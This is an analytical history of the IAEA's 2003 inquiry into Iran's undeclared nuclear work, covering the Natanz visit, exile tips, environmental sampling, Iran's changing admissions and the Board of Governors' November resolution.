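The IAEA dates the visit to 21 and 22 February, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Pledges Transparency in Its Nuclear Development* puts the tour of Natanz on Friday the 21st. ElBaradei brought both Goldschmidt, who headed safeguards, and the director in charge of inspections in Iran.

Iran said at once that Natanz was for enrichment. It insisted that it had not tried to hide the site, that notice was not due until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and that it had enriched no uranium there. ElBaradei saw a nearly finished pilot plant and a commercial plant still under construction. Aghazadeh said workers had installed over 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings at the pilot plant and would install the remaining machines by the end of the year. The commercial plant was to hold more than 50,000 centrifuges. That figure matches the ISIS estimate, but ISIS published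 its estimate after the visit and may have heard Iran's number first.

Other accounts described a more advanced pilot plant. Albright and Hinderstein wrote that about 160 centrifuges had been operating as a cascade, without uranium, and that the visitors had also seen parts for another 1,000. In March Bellona quoted anonymous sources as saying that "hundreds" of machines were ready to produce enriched uranium. The figure of 160 is compatible with "over 100" casings, but a casing is only the outer shell of a centrifuge, and a working cascade is a much greater achievement. The claim that hundreds of machines were ready to enrich uranium fits neither of the other accounts.

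Iran also confirmed that it was building a heavy-water plant at Arak. ElBaradei had planned to go there but left Iran after two days, while the rest of his team stayed. He got Iran to agree to the earlier reporting rule, modified Code 3.1, under which the Agency would have known about Natanz before construction began. Iran would not yet accept an Additional Protocol, and Aghazadeh said that too few countries had accepted one for it to be urgent.

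### Whether the Agency needed the publicity

The August press conference gave ElBaradei a source he could quote, though he could probably have raised Natanz with Iran without one. Anyone could buy satellite photographs of the site, so he could have asked Aghazadeh about those without mentioning American intelligence. It is less certain that he would have, since there is no public record of the Agency asking Iran about Natanz between the American briefing and the press conference. But that gap was three months at most, and Aghazadeh's trip to Vienna in September was a natural occasion to ask.

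The Agency's earlier behaviour supports both sides. Albright wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2011 that the press had reported important details of Iraq's attempts to buy centrifuge parts between 1988 and 1990. Despite this publicity, he argued, the IAEA had not used its authority even to ask questions. In 1992, however, its director general, Hans Blix, publicly challenged North Korea over hidden nuclear work, although some of his officials wanted to clear the country. His determination made a large difference. ElBaradei had helped Blix in that case and would probably have raised Natanz sooner or later.

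Albright makes a stronger claim for the December broadcast, saying that it forced Iran to admit to its enrichment programme after the Agency's effort had "stalled out". He recalls that ElBaradei's office was nervous beforehand but called to thank him afterwards. Albright is describing his own institute's success, though he would have had little reason to invent the nervousness. The timing gives his claim some support, since Iran had put off the visit twice before the broadcast and did not do so again. Kharrazi promised an invitation within two days.

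But the broadcast did not produce the February date. ISIS's report of 12 December already says that the IAEA expected to go in February, and ElBaradei had told *Newsday* in late November that he hoped to visit Iranian sites that might be part of a fuel cycle. At most, the broadcast may have prevented a third postponement, which was a real danger. In CNN's *Is Iran Getting Ready to Build Nuclear Weapons?* (2002), a presenter asked about the delays, and Hinderstein replied that a February visit was "by no means certain".

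Iran had other reasons to stop delaying. The United States was preparing to invade Iraq, and North Korea had announced in January that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Bush had put both countries in an "axis of evil" with Iran, and the Los Angeles Times observed that the visit gave Iran a chance to distinguish itself from them. The photographs had made it much easier to compare Iran with those countries, and nobody can say how much of Iran's cooperation came from fear of that comparison and how much from the photographs themselves.

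On balance, the Agency was already pursuing the matter, but slowly, and Iran faced no consequences for making it wait. The December broadcast put pressure on Iran, because another postponement would have looked like an admission to governments and journalists who had seen pictures of the site. Without the exiles there would probably have been no broadcast that winter, since ISIS found the site only after the exiles named the place. The Agency would probably still have asked about Natanz, but it would have waited longer for an answer.

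A few months' delay would have mattered because Iran planned to start the pilot plant in June 2003. Inspectors returned to Natanz three times between March and early June, before the planned start, to check the design and take samples. If they had first arrived after Iran had put uranium into the centrifuges, they would have had no earlier samples for comparison, making it harder to tell old traces from new ones.

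### The cost of warning Iran

Publicity also showed Iran how much outsiders knew. From 14 August it could read which sites, companies and managers the exiles had named, and it had 191 days to prepare for visitors. Iran could not hide two halls each larger than four football pitches, but a state with that much warning can move equipment, clean a workshop, destroy records and rehearse its staff.

In Washington that February, the exiles said Iran had removed equipment from Natanz before the inspectors came. ElBaradei mentioned no irregularities, and no public evidence has confirmed the claim. The claim was also convenient for the exiles, because it would protect their reputation if the visit turned up less than they had promised. An inspectorate should ask anyone who makes such a claim what was removed, when, and where it went, since it might still be able to check those details.

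Even if the allegation had been kept secret, the Agency still could not have made a surprise inspection. *Iran's Nuclear Activities*, a paper by Zak published that December, describes four visits that the IAEA had made since 1991 at Iran's invitation. The two sides agreed in advance on the dates, places and equipment. The Agency wanted to avoid an atmosphere of mistrust, so its inspectors did not even carry satellite navigation receivers, which would have shown whether their hosts had taken them to the right place. When the inspectors reported no findings, Iran presented the result as a clean bill of health. Under such arrangements, Iran would have learned of the Agency's interest as soon as ElBaradei asked for a visit. The press conference therefore gave Iran only about a month's extra warning of inspections at Natanz and Arak.

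Publicly naming the companies may have hindered the inspectors more than publicising the two large sites, which Iran could not move. Jafarzadeh named Kala-Electric in August, and the Agency raised the firm's workshop with Iran in February. If the exiles had given the name only to the IAEA, Iran would have had less reason to prepare the workshop before the inspectors asked to see it. The exiles could have publicised the sites and passed on the company names in confidence, but they wanted attention, and the names helped make their story credible to reporters.

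An inspectorate that expects a tip to become public can limit the damage by buying satellite images of the site before and after the disclosure. If the state then clears the site, it may create new evidence against itself. Some time after August 2003, Iran razed the buildings at Lavizan-Shian, a suspected weapons research centre in Tehran. Satellite photographs showed the cleared ground, and Iran had to explain it, saying that the defence ministry had returned the land to the city after a dispute. Satellites cannot show whether the inside of a workshop has been cleaned, so inspectors there have to depend on samples and on what the staff tell them.

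## Testing Iran's account until it admitted 18 years of work

When Iran showed ElBaradei the plants at Natanz in February 2003, it also gave the IAEA a history of its centrifuge work. It said its engineers had started in 1997, learned what they needed from scientific publications and patents, and tested their designs with computer models and spinning rotors. It also said they had never put uranium into a centrifuge in Iran. If this was true, Iran had broken no rule by developing centrifuges, since it had to report uranium but not machines.

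By 10 November Iran had withdrawn almost all of its earlier account. The inspectors concentrated on statements they could check against physical evidence, such as the weight of a gas cylinder or the dust on a machine, and took the results back to Tehran. Iran usually admitted little beyond what the new evidence showed, so it gave two or three versions of events on several subjects.

| Iran's first account | The test and its result | Iran's later account | What mainly produced the admission |
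|---|---|---|---|
| No report of any uranium imported in 1991 | China confirmed the shipments | Iran had received 1.8 tonnes (February) | The supplier |
| 1.9 kg of UF6 had leaked through faulty valves | Inspectors noticed that a cylinder was too light and doubted the leak | Iran had fed the gas into centrifuges (October) | Weighing, then diplomatic pressure |
| The Kalaye Electric workshop only made parts | Samples contained LEU and HEU even after Iran had rebuilt the premises | Iran had tested centrifuges there with uranium (October) | Probably an exile tip, then samples and diplomatic pressure |
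| The programme began in 1997 and used published information | Experts judged this impossible, and samples from Natanz contained HEU | It began in 1985 with foreign drawings and parts (August) | Expert judgement and samples |
| Iran had not tested the hardest steps in making UF6 | Waste from a Tehran laboratory contained the wrong kind of uranium | Iran had made kilograms of the materials in experiments (August and October) | A sample, then diplomatic pressure |
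| Iran had done no laser enrichment | Inspectors visited a site the exiles had named and asked about missing equipment | Iran had run a laser enrichment programme since 1991 (October) | A tip and persistent questions, then diplomatic pressure |
| No report of plutonium separation | Inspectors had taken samples but had no results | Iran had separated a small amount (October) | Diplomatic pressure |

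### Uranium from China

Iran made its first admission in response to a question the IAEA asked in February about nuclear material another state had supplied. That state had confirmed the supply only recently, after repeated enquiries. *IAEA Report Highlights Inconsistencies in Iranian Statements About*, Kerr's article for the Arms Control Association, identifies the supplier as China. China sent the material in 1991, before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

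Iran now acknowledged receiving 1,000 kg of UF6, 400 kg of uranium tetrafluoride (UF4) and 400 kg of uranium dioxide (UO2). UF4 is used to make UF6, and UO2 is the usual material for reactor fuel. Iran was keeping all three at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories in Tehran, which it had also not declared. There is no sign that the exiles contributed to this admission.

China's confirmation may have been the most useful information the Agency received all year. It established a breach straight away and gave inspectors a known quantity of uranium to look for. They could weigh what was left, sample it and ask what had happened to the rest.

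In March inspectors checked the three cylinders that held the UF6 and found one of the two small ones lighter than Iran had declared. Iranian officials replied that 1.9 kg had escaped through leaking valves on both small cylinders. In April they added that staff had noticed the leaks only a year earlier, and by August they also blamed the heat, since the storage area reached 55°C in summer. The heat explanation had some basis, because UF6 is a solid at room temperature and turns directly into gas at about 56°C.

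The missing 1.9 kg of gas was less than 0.2% of the UF6. In a working plant, such a shortfall could easily be a measuring error or residue in the pipes, but Iran said that nobody had ever used the gas in these cylinders. It was far too little for a weapon, because 1.9 kg of natural UF6 contains only about 9 grams of uranium-235, and a bomb takes many kilograms. But it was enough to test whether a centrifuge works, as a State Department official suggested to the Arms Control Association in June, according to Kerr.

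Inspectors took samples where the cylinders had stood and examined the cylinders again in September. The IAEA challenged Iran's claim of a leak on technical grounds, and in October Iran admitted that it had used the 1.9 kg to test centrifuges at Kalaye Electric.

That left the contamination in the storage room under the roof of the Tehran Research Reactor building unexplained. In February 2004 Iran said that the source was probably different bottles, containing UF6 that its own chemists had made. In November 2004 the IAEA still considered a leak technically implausible, but said it could pursue the matter only if new information turned up.

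### Centrifuges that had supposedly never held uranium

In April the IAEA proposed sending centrifuge specialists to find out how Iran could have built the machines at Natanz without testing them on uranium. The specialists met Iranian officials from 7 to 11 June. They asked how Iran knew the enrichment factor of its centrifuges, which is how much richer in uranium-235 the gas is when it leaves the machine than when it enters. Developers normally measure this by running UF6 through a machine. The Iranians said they had taken the figure from original drawings.

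That answer was hard to reconcile with Iran's statement that it had worked from published literature, and the experts asked to see the drawings. Iran produced redrawn copies in August, including a design for a cascade of 164 machines, but did not show the Agency the requested drawings until October.

The experts concluded that the machines were recognisably an early European design, and that Iran could not have developed them to the level seen at Natanz from published information and computer simulations alone, without testing them on UF6. The IAEA published these conclusions in August. According to Kerr, a French report in May of that year had said the technology was probably Pakistani. Both accounts could be right, since Pakistan's early centrifuges were copies of European ones.

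The experts' conclusion about testing was a judgement based largely on what other countries had needed to do, and it could not show when or where Iran had tested anything. A country with complete foreign instructions might also need fewer tests than one starting from published papers. But Iran claimed to have managed without foreign help or uranium, and the experts' finding made it very hard to maintain both claims.

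Iran gave up the claim about foreign help first. At meetings from 9 to 12 August, its officials said that Iran had decided in 1985, not 1997, to start the programme, and that a foreign intermediary had supplied centrifuge drawings in about 1987. Iran had also bought around 2,000 components and some partly assembled units abroad. The early machines kept crashing, which the officials blamed on poor parts. But the officials still denied that any centrifuge had held uranium.

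Their statements about other gases changed too. In February they said they had tested rotors with and without inert gas, which does not react with the machine. In August they said they had used no gas at all, and in October that they had run a test with xenon in 1998. Xenon is not nuclear material, so the test was not a breach. Poor briefing could explain some of these changes, but they gave the experts little reason to trust the denial about uranium.

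### What a speck of uranium can show

Dust from Natanz had already made Iran's claim of a home-grown programme hard to defend. Inspectors collect such dust by environmental sampling, wiping surfaces with clean cloths and sending the cloths to specialised laboratories. A speck of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across contains more than ten billion uranium atoms. A mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight, can measure how many of them belong to each isotope.

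Measuring the specks separately is important because an average can hide highly enriched uranium. Suppose a cloth picks up 99 specks of natural uranium and one speck of the same size that contains 36% uranium-235. A laboratory that dissolved them all together would measure an average of about 1.1% and might conclude that someone had enriched uranium very slightly.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Uranium with clearly more than that has been enriched, and uranium with clearly less, called depleted uranium, is usually left over from enrichment. Uranium-236 hardly exists in nature but forms inside reactors, so a raised level suggests that someone recovered the uranium from used fuel. Ordinary chemistry barely changes these proportions, so they still indicate which stock the uranium could have come from after a laboratory has dissolved it, turned it into a gas or cast it as metal.

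An enrichment plant produces depleted uranium along with enriched, so a room with many enriched specks but almost no depleted ones looks more like a place where somebody brought in contaminated equipment than one where uranium was enriched. Isotopes alone cannot show who enriched the uranium or in which country.

Inspectors took their first samples at the Natanz pilot plant between March and June, before Iran put uranium hexafluoride (UF6) into a centrifuge there on 25 June. The laboratories found particles of highly enriched uranium (HEU). Iran had declared no such material and said there had been no uranium in the plant before the samples were taken, so by its own account the particles could not have come from the plant's normal operation.

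The Agency gave Iran the first results on 11 June. The public learned of them about five weeks later, when unnamed diplomats told Reuters that inspectors had found enriched uranium, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Report* (2003). The IAEA's spokeswoman would say only that sampling was continuing. Press reports summarised by the Wisconsin Project wrongly dated the sampling to mid-July, after the plant had started up, which made the finding look weaker than it was.

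Iran might have enriched the uranium secretly, bought it, or imported machine parts already contaminated with it. In August it chose the last explanation, which was the least damaging but meant admitting that the parts were foreign. At the same meetings, Iran moved its stated start date for the programme back to 1985, so nobody can say whether the HEU or the experts' findings did more to change its account.

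### Getting into Kalaye Electric

The exiles probably directed the Agency to the workshop where Iran had tested its centrifuges. On 20 February, the day before ElBaradei reached Natanz, they told reporters in Washington that a company called Kala Electric was hiding a centrifuge-testing site behind its registration as a watch factory (Baragona, 2003, *IRAN / NUCLEAR*, VOA). Their speech of August 2002 had mentioned only the company's office. The IAEA cited "open sources" when it raised the workshop in the talks that followed. It never named them, but they were more probably reports of this new claim than of the August speech.

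The exiles may have been wrong about the location. They gave an address on the Ab-Ali highway and described two warehouses, each 450 metres long. Reuters' *DAYS BEFORE INTERNATIONAL INSPECTORS ARE EXPECTED TO VISIT TWO NUCLEAR SITES* (2003) took this to mean the town of Ab-Ali, about 30 km east of Tehran. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* described the workshop the inspectors eventually saw as a small complex north-west of the capital. The exiles seem to have known the company and what it did, but they either misdescribed the workshop or described a different site.

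Iran first refused to let inspectors into the workshop, then showed them part of the premises in March. They could not enter one building because, Iran said, it was used only for storage and nobody had the keys. In February, the exiles had predicted that Iran would try almost the same trick at Natanz by locking a test building and calling it a warehouse.

Inspectors saw the whole workshop in May, but Iran did not let them take samples. It refused again in July, a month after the Board heard ElBaradei's request for permission. It agreed in August, but by then builders had changed the premises considerably. Iran said it was converting a store into a laboratory. In its November 2004 report, the IAEA described these changes as an attempt to prevent inspectors from detecting the use of nuclear material. Iran had also moved equipment to another company in Tehran before inspectors could sample the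 workshop.

The rebuilding did not remove all the dust. The laboratories found types of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared, and the Agency presented the results to Iran on 16 September. Particles with about 36% uranium-235 came mainly from one room. The Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran’s Nuclear Disclosure* quotes a later IAEA finding that the contamination there suggested "more than just trace quantities". Samples from the workshop and from imported parts contained uranium enriched to as much as 70%, but practically no depleted uranium.

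In October Iran admitted that it had put UF6 into centrifuges at Kalaye in 1999 and 2002. In the last tests it used up to 19 centrifuges and enriched the uranium to 1.2% uranium-235. There were no detailed technical reports to support this, but the man who had run the work from 1992 to 2001 provided his personal notebooks.

If Iran's new account was true, the tests it admitted to had enriched uranium to only 1.2% and could not have produced the particles at Kalaye enriched to 36% and 70%. Those particles were still useful to the inquiry, because Iran could not explain them without discussing where its centrifuges had come from and what it had done with them. By late 2004 the IAEA's results tended to support the claim that much of the highly enriched uranium had arrived on imported parts.

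Iran said it had dismantled the test equipment at Kalaye at the end of 2002, after the exiles had named the company but before the Agency asked about it. Iran might have been removing evidence, or moving the work to Natanz as planned. In early October 2003 officials told inspectors that they had scrapped all the centrifuges from Kalaye, but by the end of the month they were showing them to the Agency at Natanz.

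### Uranium that Iran had written off

Iran's first account of its conversion plant at Esfahan had the same weakness as its account of the centrifuges. Officials said they had tested the simpler chemical steps with uranium but not the difficult ones, in which UO2 becomes UF4 and UF4 becomes UF6. For those, they said, they had relied on a foreign supplier's drawings and test reports. The Agency's specialists thought this was an odd way to build a large plant, since engineers normally test every process on a small scale first.

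A sample then showed that Iran had tried at least one of the difficult steps. Inspectors checked waste at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories, where Iran had processed some of its Chinese uranium. In July the results showed depleted UF4 mixed with natural UF4. The Chinese uranium was all natural, and chemical processing could not have depleted it, so some of the waste must have come from another stock.

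Iran had imported 50 kg of depleted UO2 in 1977. The Agency had exempted it from safeguards at Iran's request, and when the exemption ended in 1998, Iran reported that 13.1 kg had been lost in fuel experiments. If some of that UO2 was now UF4, someone must have converted it. On 19 August Iran acknowledged that its chemists had converted UO2 to UF4 on a laboratory scale.

On 9 October Iran disclosed much more, saying that between 1981 and 1993 it had made practically all the important conversion materials, including UF6, in kilogram quantities. The sample had forced the August admission but could not have revealed the rest. By October the Board had demanded complete information on conversion before the end of the month.

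The written-off uranium shows how a state can hide material in its accounts. Chemists always lose some uranium in pipes, filters and waste, so a loss on paper is not suspicious in itself. Iran did this again during the inquiry. Earlier in 2003 it had declared about 9.4 kg of the Chinese UF4 as lost, but it later admitted converting this into 6.5 kg of UF6 in the early 1990s.

Samples sometimes supported Iran's explanations, so an unexpected particle was not in itself proof of guilt. Inspectors had also found particles of depleted uranium in shielded cells in Tehran, and Iran suggested that they could have come from containers sent by other countries. The IAEA compared the particles with samples from those countries and agreed that this was possible.

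More than half of the 13.1 kg had gone into work that Iran had kept secret. In its letter of 21 October, Iran admitted making pellets from about 7 kg of depleted UO2 and irradiating them in the Tehran Research Reactor between 1988 and 1992. The irradiation turned some of the uranium-238 into plutonium. Staff then processed 3 kg of the pellets and separated the plutonium in three glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets with built-in gloves. Iran said they had wanted to learn about the fuel cycle and gain experience in reprocessing.

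Diplomatic pressure is the only cause of this admission that the record directly supports. No published tip, supplier's statement or sample forced it. Plutonium separation was not on the Board's list of demands in September, nor among the topics that the IAEA recorded for ElBaradei's talks in Tehran on 16 October. Iran did have reason to fear discovery, because inspectors had taken samples that summer from shielded cells at the research centre where the separation had taken place. They had no results yet, and Iran may have decided to confess before the results exposed the work.

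In May 2004 Iran, which had first reported micrograms of plutonium, accepted the IAEA's estimate of about 100 milligrams. A bomb would take tens of thousands of times as much. The IAEA also doubted Iran's dates for the work. One plutonium isotope decays into americium at a known rate, so the proportion of americium shows how long ago the plutonium was purified. In November 2004 the measurements still suggested that some purification had happened after the date when Iran said it had stopped.

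### What became of the exiles' other tips

The exiles named more sites during 2003, and inspectors visited three of them. Those visits are a small test of how useful the group was after it became famous for Natanz.

The National Council of Resistance of Iran's *Information on Newly-Detected Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime*, dated 27 May 2003, describes two sites west of Tehran, at Lashkar Ab'ad and Ramandeh. The group said both were smaller enrichment laboratories, meant to support Natanz and to replace it if an enemy bombed it. Iran was testing several centrifuges in a 50-by-30-metre hall at Lashkar Ab'ad, according to the group.

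Inspectors asked to visit both places. Iran refused in July but agreed in August. At Lashkar Ab'ad they found a laser laboratory and no enrichment work. Iranian officials said staff had used the laboratory for research on laser fusion and had since removed equipment they no longer needed, including a large vacuum vessel. A week later Iran added that the closest it had come to laser enrichment was a student's thesis on a gas that contains no uranium.

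Laser enrichment uses light tuned so precisely that it affects only uranium-235 atoms, which can then be collected separately. On 6 October Iran showed inspectors the 5-metre-long vacuum vessel in a warehouse at Karaj. Officials said that nobody had ever used it and that they had packed it for return to the manufacturer.

Later that month, Iran admitted that Lashkar Ab'ad had been a pilot plant for laser enrichment, and that scientists had used the vessel for experiments on uranium metal in late 2002 and January 2003. Iran had dismantled the equipment in May and taken it to Karaj with the uranium. The exiles had correctly identified Lashkar Ab'ad as an enrichment site but were wrong about the technology. The name of the front company they identified, Noor-Afza-Gostar, contains the Persian words for light and increasing, a hint at lasers that they seem to have missed.

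Iran declared that the experiments had enriched uranium to only 0.8%, barely above the natural level. An earlier laser laboratory in Tehran had averaged 8% and peaked at 13%, but only in milligram quantities. The Agency's experts thought that the system Iran had ordered for Lashkar Ab'ad could have made HEU if the supplier had delivered all of it. With the equipment that did arrive, Iran could have made only grams.

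The tip was valuable mainly because it supplied an address. The IAEA had already sent Iran questions about laser enrichment on 26 February, three months before the exiles named the site on 27 May. Nobody has published the exact date in May when Iran dismantled the plant, so it is unclear whether Iran was reacting to the exiles or to the Agency. If Iran had cleared the plant before the exiles named it, the publicity did no harm there.

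Iran's secrecy about the lasers had also made its work on uranium metal look more suspicious. Iran had turned most of its Chinese UF4 into the metal, which its reactors did not need, and a State Department official told the Arms Control Association that the most likely use was in warheads. Iran said the metal was for shielding and for reactor types it had once considered. In October it admitted that it had also wanted the metal for laser enrichment. The IAEA later found that explanation credible for the metal production line at Esfahan.

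Ramandeh belonged to the atomic energy organisation, as the exiles had implied, but inspectors found mainly agricultural research there. The site was part of the same Karaj centre that stored the laser equipment. Nothing published shows that the warehouse was at Ramandeh, or that anyone enriched uranium there.

The third site was Kolahdouz, an industrial complex in western Tehran. At an event on 8 July, reported in Reuters' *PRESS CONFERENCE IN WASHINGTON BY THE NATIONAL COUNCIL OF RESISTANCE OF IRAN* (2003), Jafarzadeh said it was a pilot enrichment plant, hidden among warehouses and supervised by the defence ministry. He would not name his sources and offered no substantive evidence. An American official said the group had a "checkered record". Inspectors visited three places in the complex on 5 October and saw no enrichment work, and their samples showed no sign of nuclear material.

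Iran had almost three months to clear Kolahdouz, so an empty building by itself would prove little. The clean samples are better evidence, because dust at Kalaye had survived the removal of equipment and months of rebuilding. But they don't rule out a plant that Iran had planned and not yet supplied with uranium, and Jafarzadeh had said that enrichment "will take place" at Kolahdouz.

Counting Kalaye, the exiles' 2003 tips led inspectors to two places where Iran had enriched uranium and two where they found no trace of enrichment. That is a good result from a few short visits, but four sites are far too few to estimate how often the group was right. The exiles had been equally confident about all four, so the Agency did well to treat their tips only as reasons to visit.

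### The October deadline

On 12 September the IAEA Board gave Iran until the end of October to answer the outstanding questions. It wanted a full list of imported centrifuge equipment, unrestricted access for inspectors, complete information on conversion, and a response to the experts' finding that Iran must have tested its centrifuges. It asked ElBaradei for a report that would let it reach "definitive conclusions" in November. These could include a formal finding of non-compliance, which would send the matter to the UN Security Council.

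The deadline gave the technical evidence political consequences. Previously, Iran could answer each new result with a partial admission and wait for the next. Now the Board would judge whatever was still unexplained when the deadline passed, and Iran did not know what the laboratories would report before then. The IAEA had not yet sampled some of Iran's centrifuge parts and equipment.

On 16 October Hassan Rohani, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told ElBaradei that Iran had decided to fully disclose its past and present nuclear activities. Five days later the foreign ministers of France, Germany and Britain agreed a joint statement with Iran in Tehran. Iran said it would voluntarily suspend enrichment and reprocessing, and the ministers offered the prospect of easier access to modern technology once Iran had settled the concerns about its programme.

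Rohani had promised full disclosure before the ministers arrived, so their visit cannot have produced that decision, though earlier contacts with their governments may have helped. It is easier to credit the ministers with the suspension. The Board had asked for a suspension in September, and by then Iran had ignored a milder request from June not to put uranium into the pilot plant.

Aghazadeh's letter to ElBaradei is dated 21 October, the same day as the joint statement, and reached the Agency two days later. In it Iran admitted the centrifuge tests, the laser programme and the plutonium work, and gave more detail on conversion. Aghazadeh asked the Agency to consider Iran's reasons for keeping quiet, above all its fear that sanctions would cut it off from nuclear technology. That fear was reasonable, since several foreign contracts had already fallen through. But it better explains why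 Iran would hide its suppliers than why Iran told inspectors that a gas cylinder had leaked.

Inspectors returned on 27 October to go through the letter with the people who had done the work. On 10 November Iran accepted the text of an Additional Protocol and announced that the suspension had begun. The IAEA reported the same day that Iran's policy of concealment had "continued until last month", but it praised the recent cooperation and said Iran was now letting inspectors into every place they asked to see.

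### What the 18 years covered

The November report also stated that Iran had acknowledged developing centrifuge enrichment for 18 years and laser enrichment for 12, a statement that made headlines. The 18 years run from the 1985 decision to 2003. Iran had already disclosed the starting date in August, before the October letter.

The IAEA did not explain how it got 12 years for the lasers, but it probably counted from 1991, when Iran signed a contract for a laboratory in Tehran that could enrich uranium in milligram amounts, and for 50 kg of uranium metal to use in it. Iran had signed two earlier laser contracts, in 1975 and the late 1970s, but the equipment from the first never worked properly, and the supplier did not deliver everything under the second.

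Neither figure measures how long Iran had been breaching its safeguards agreement, because designing centrifuges and running them empty did not violate it. Iran said it first put uranium into a centrifuge in 1999, fourteen years after the programme began. But its unreported conversion experiments, which were also breaches, went back to 1981. Reading "18 years" as 18 years of secret enrichment therefore greatly overstates the centrifuge work and may lead readers to overlook the conversion experiments.

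Iran's October 2003 account was also incomplete. In January 2004, in answer to another IAEA question, Iran admitted that it had obtained drawings of a more advanced centrifuge, the P-2, and had paid a private company to work on it. It said it had meant to include this in its later declarations under the Additional Protocol. Iran also said it had received the drawings in about 1995 and had done nothing with them until 2002. But the contractor had modified the design soon after first seeing it, and the IAEA was not satisfied that the drawings had gone unused for seven years.

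## Turning the findings into a formal judgement

By 10 November 2003 the IAEA had a long list of things Iran had hidden, but only its Board of Governors could declare the country in non-compliance. The Agency's staff establish the facts, the director general reports them, and the Board's 35 member states decide whether they amount to non-compliance. The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report such a finding to the UN Security Council. Governors take instructions from their capitals, so they also consider how a finding would affect negotiations and alliances.

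In the November report the staff kept to this division. They listed Iran's failures to report uranium and to supply design information, and counted concealment as a separate failure. They called all this "breaches" and left the statute's term, "non-compliance", to the Board. They also concluded that Iran had followed a policy of concealment, with information "slow in coming, changing and contradictory", but that there was "no evidence" so far that the hidden work was related to a weapons programme.

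### "Evidence" or "proof"

The second conclusion angered the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Questions U.N. Findings on Iran’s Bid for Nuclear Arms* reported that John Bolton, the senior US arms control official, called it "simply impossible to believe" after 18 years of secret work and so many breaches. On 21 November the American ambassador to the Agency, Kenneth Brill, told the Board that the right word would have been "proof", not "evidence". *US envoy criticizes UN agency report as too soft on Iran* (Jahn, 2003) reports that ElBaradei called the criticism "disingenuous" and quoted a law dictionary to show that the two words can be interchangeable. He also brought up Iraq, where nobody had found the nuclear weapons programme that Washington had accused Saddam of running.

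Brill was right about the word "evidence", which means anything that makes a claim more likely. A state that wants a bomb is more likely to spend years deceiving inspectors about enrichment than one that does not. The deception was therefore weak evidence of a weapons programme, weak because a state afraid of losing its suppliers might do the same. ElBaradei himself told Time that the Agency had "no proof" of such a programme, and Britain's delegate paraphrased the report in the same way.

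ElBaradei had a better case on the substance. He told Time that the Agency was not "in the business of judging intentions", and his inspectors had nothing that tied the undeclared uranium to a weapon. He had not cleared Iran either, since the report immediately warned that it would take some time to conclude that the programme was peaceful. "No evidence" described only what inspectors had found by then, and in 2011 the Agency did report signs of organised weapons-related work before the end of 2003.

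### Iran's defence

Iran set out its case on the day Brill spoke. The Iranian government's *Ministry's Response to IAEA Report* (2003) starts from a bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that forgo nuclear weapons have a right to peaceful nuclear technology and other members undertake to help them get it. Iran argued that other members had broken the bargain first. Its power reactor at Bushehr should have started producing electricity in 1980, but foreign firms had repeatedly broken their contracts and it was still unfinished. Iran said this had left it with "no other option" than to buy mainly through unofficial channels, and that it had kept quiet only to avoid further obstruction. It called its failures "procedural, not substantive", and said they mostly involved micrograms and milligrams of material.

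Iran's account of how suppliers treated it is largely fair, and the treaty does recognise its right to peaceful nuclear technology. But a grievance against suppliers does not remove its duty to report uranium to inspectors, whose job is to show other states that the technology is being used peacefully. If each state could stop reporting whenever it thought others had treated it badly, safeguards could not provide that assurance.

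The point about quantities is only partly true. Iran had separated very little plutonium, and its lasers had enriched tiny amounts of uranium. But according to the IAEA, its chemists had also turned 376.6 kg of UF4 into uranium metal in 113 experiments. In any case, early research uses small amounts whether its purpose is a power station or a bomb. Iran also cited the Agency as finding the material "not suitable for nuclear weapon purposes". The Agency had judged that the material would need further processing first, which is much less reassuring.

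### The November compromise

The United States had wanted a finding even earlier. In September it told the Board that the known facts would "fully justify" an immediate finding, according to Scoop's *IAEA Gives Iran One Last Chance to Disclose Nukes* (2003), but it accepted that other members preferred to wait. In November a diplomat told Jahn that only Canada, Australia and Japan supported the American position.

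This isolation had several causes. Kerr, in *Iran Slapped for Clandestine Nuclear Activities*, quotes an American official as saying that Germany and others had assured Iran that the IAEA alone would handle the matter. A finding of non-compliance would have broken that assurance. Iran had also just accepted an Additional Protocol and suspended enrichment, and it could reverse both steps. Iran's chief delegate, Ali Akbar Salehi, replied "They all go together" when a reporter asked how far those steps depended on a mild resolution.

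The Iraq war had damaged the credibility of American claims about secret weapons, as ElBaradei had pointed out. It probably also made some governments fear that a referral to the Security Council would be a step towards another war, though that is harder to document. The Board normally adopted such resolutions by consensus, so Washington needed almost every member to acquiesce, not just a majority.

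On 26 November the Board "strongly deplore[d]" Iran's "breaches of its obligation to comply" with its safeguards agreement, wording that stopped just short of the term "non-compliance". In return for dropping that term, the United States obtained a trigger clause, under which the Board would meet immediately and consider all its options if "any further serious Iranian failures" came to light. The Board also considered it essential that Iran's declarations were now the "correct, complete and final picture". Britain's delegate was more specific, saying in the *UK Statement* (2003) that further significant breaches, or evidence of further concealment, would leave Britain "no option but to support" a report to the Security Council.

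### What the "full picture" left out

In its paper for the Board, Iran described its October letter as "complete, accurate and consistent". By January 2004 Iran had admitted that the letter left out its drawings of the advanced P-2 centrifuge and the contractor's work on them.

It is debatable whether this omission should have set off the trigger clause. Iran said the work had involved no uranium, in which case it had broken its promise of full disclosure but perhaps not its safeguards agreement. The omission clearly met Britain's test, which included concealment. Yet the Board passed another resolution in March without referring Iran to the Security Council, and Britain, France and Germany continued to oppose a referral while they negotiated.

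Other gaps appeared more slowly. *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 2006) passed an IAEA brief on unresolved issues to the Security Council. In January 2005 Iran had shown inspectors a handwritten page recording an offer that the smuggling network made in 1987. The offer covered a disassembled centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant, materials for 2,000 machines and equipment for casting uranium. Iran said it had received only part of this from the network. Most of the items had been in the October 2003 declaration, the Agency noted, but the offer itself was new.

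Iran also turned out to have a 15-page document on casting enriched and depleted uranium metal into hemispheres, which the IAEA linked to making weapon components. The document gave no dimensions for the parts, so it was not a bomb design. Iran said the network had supplied it without being asked. Iran refused to give the IAEA a copy but let inspectors put the document under seal.

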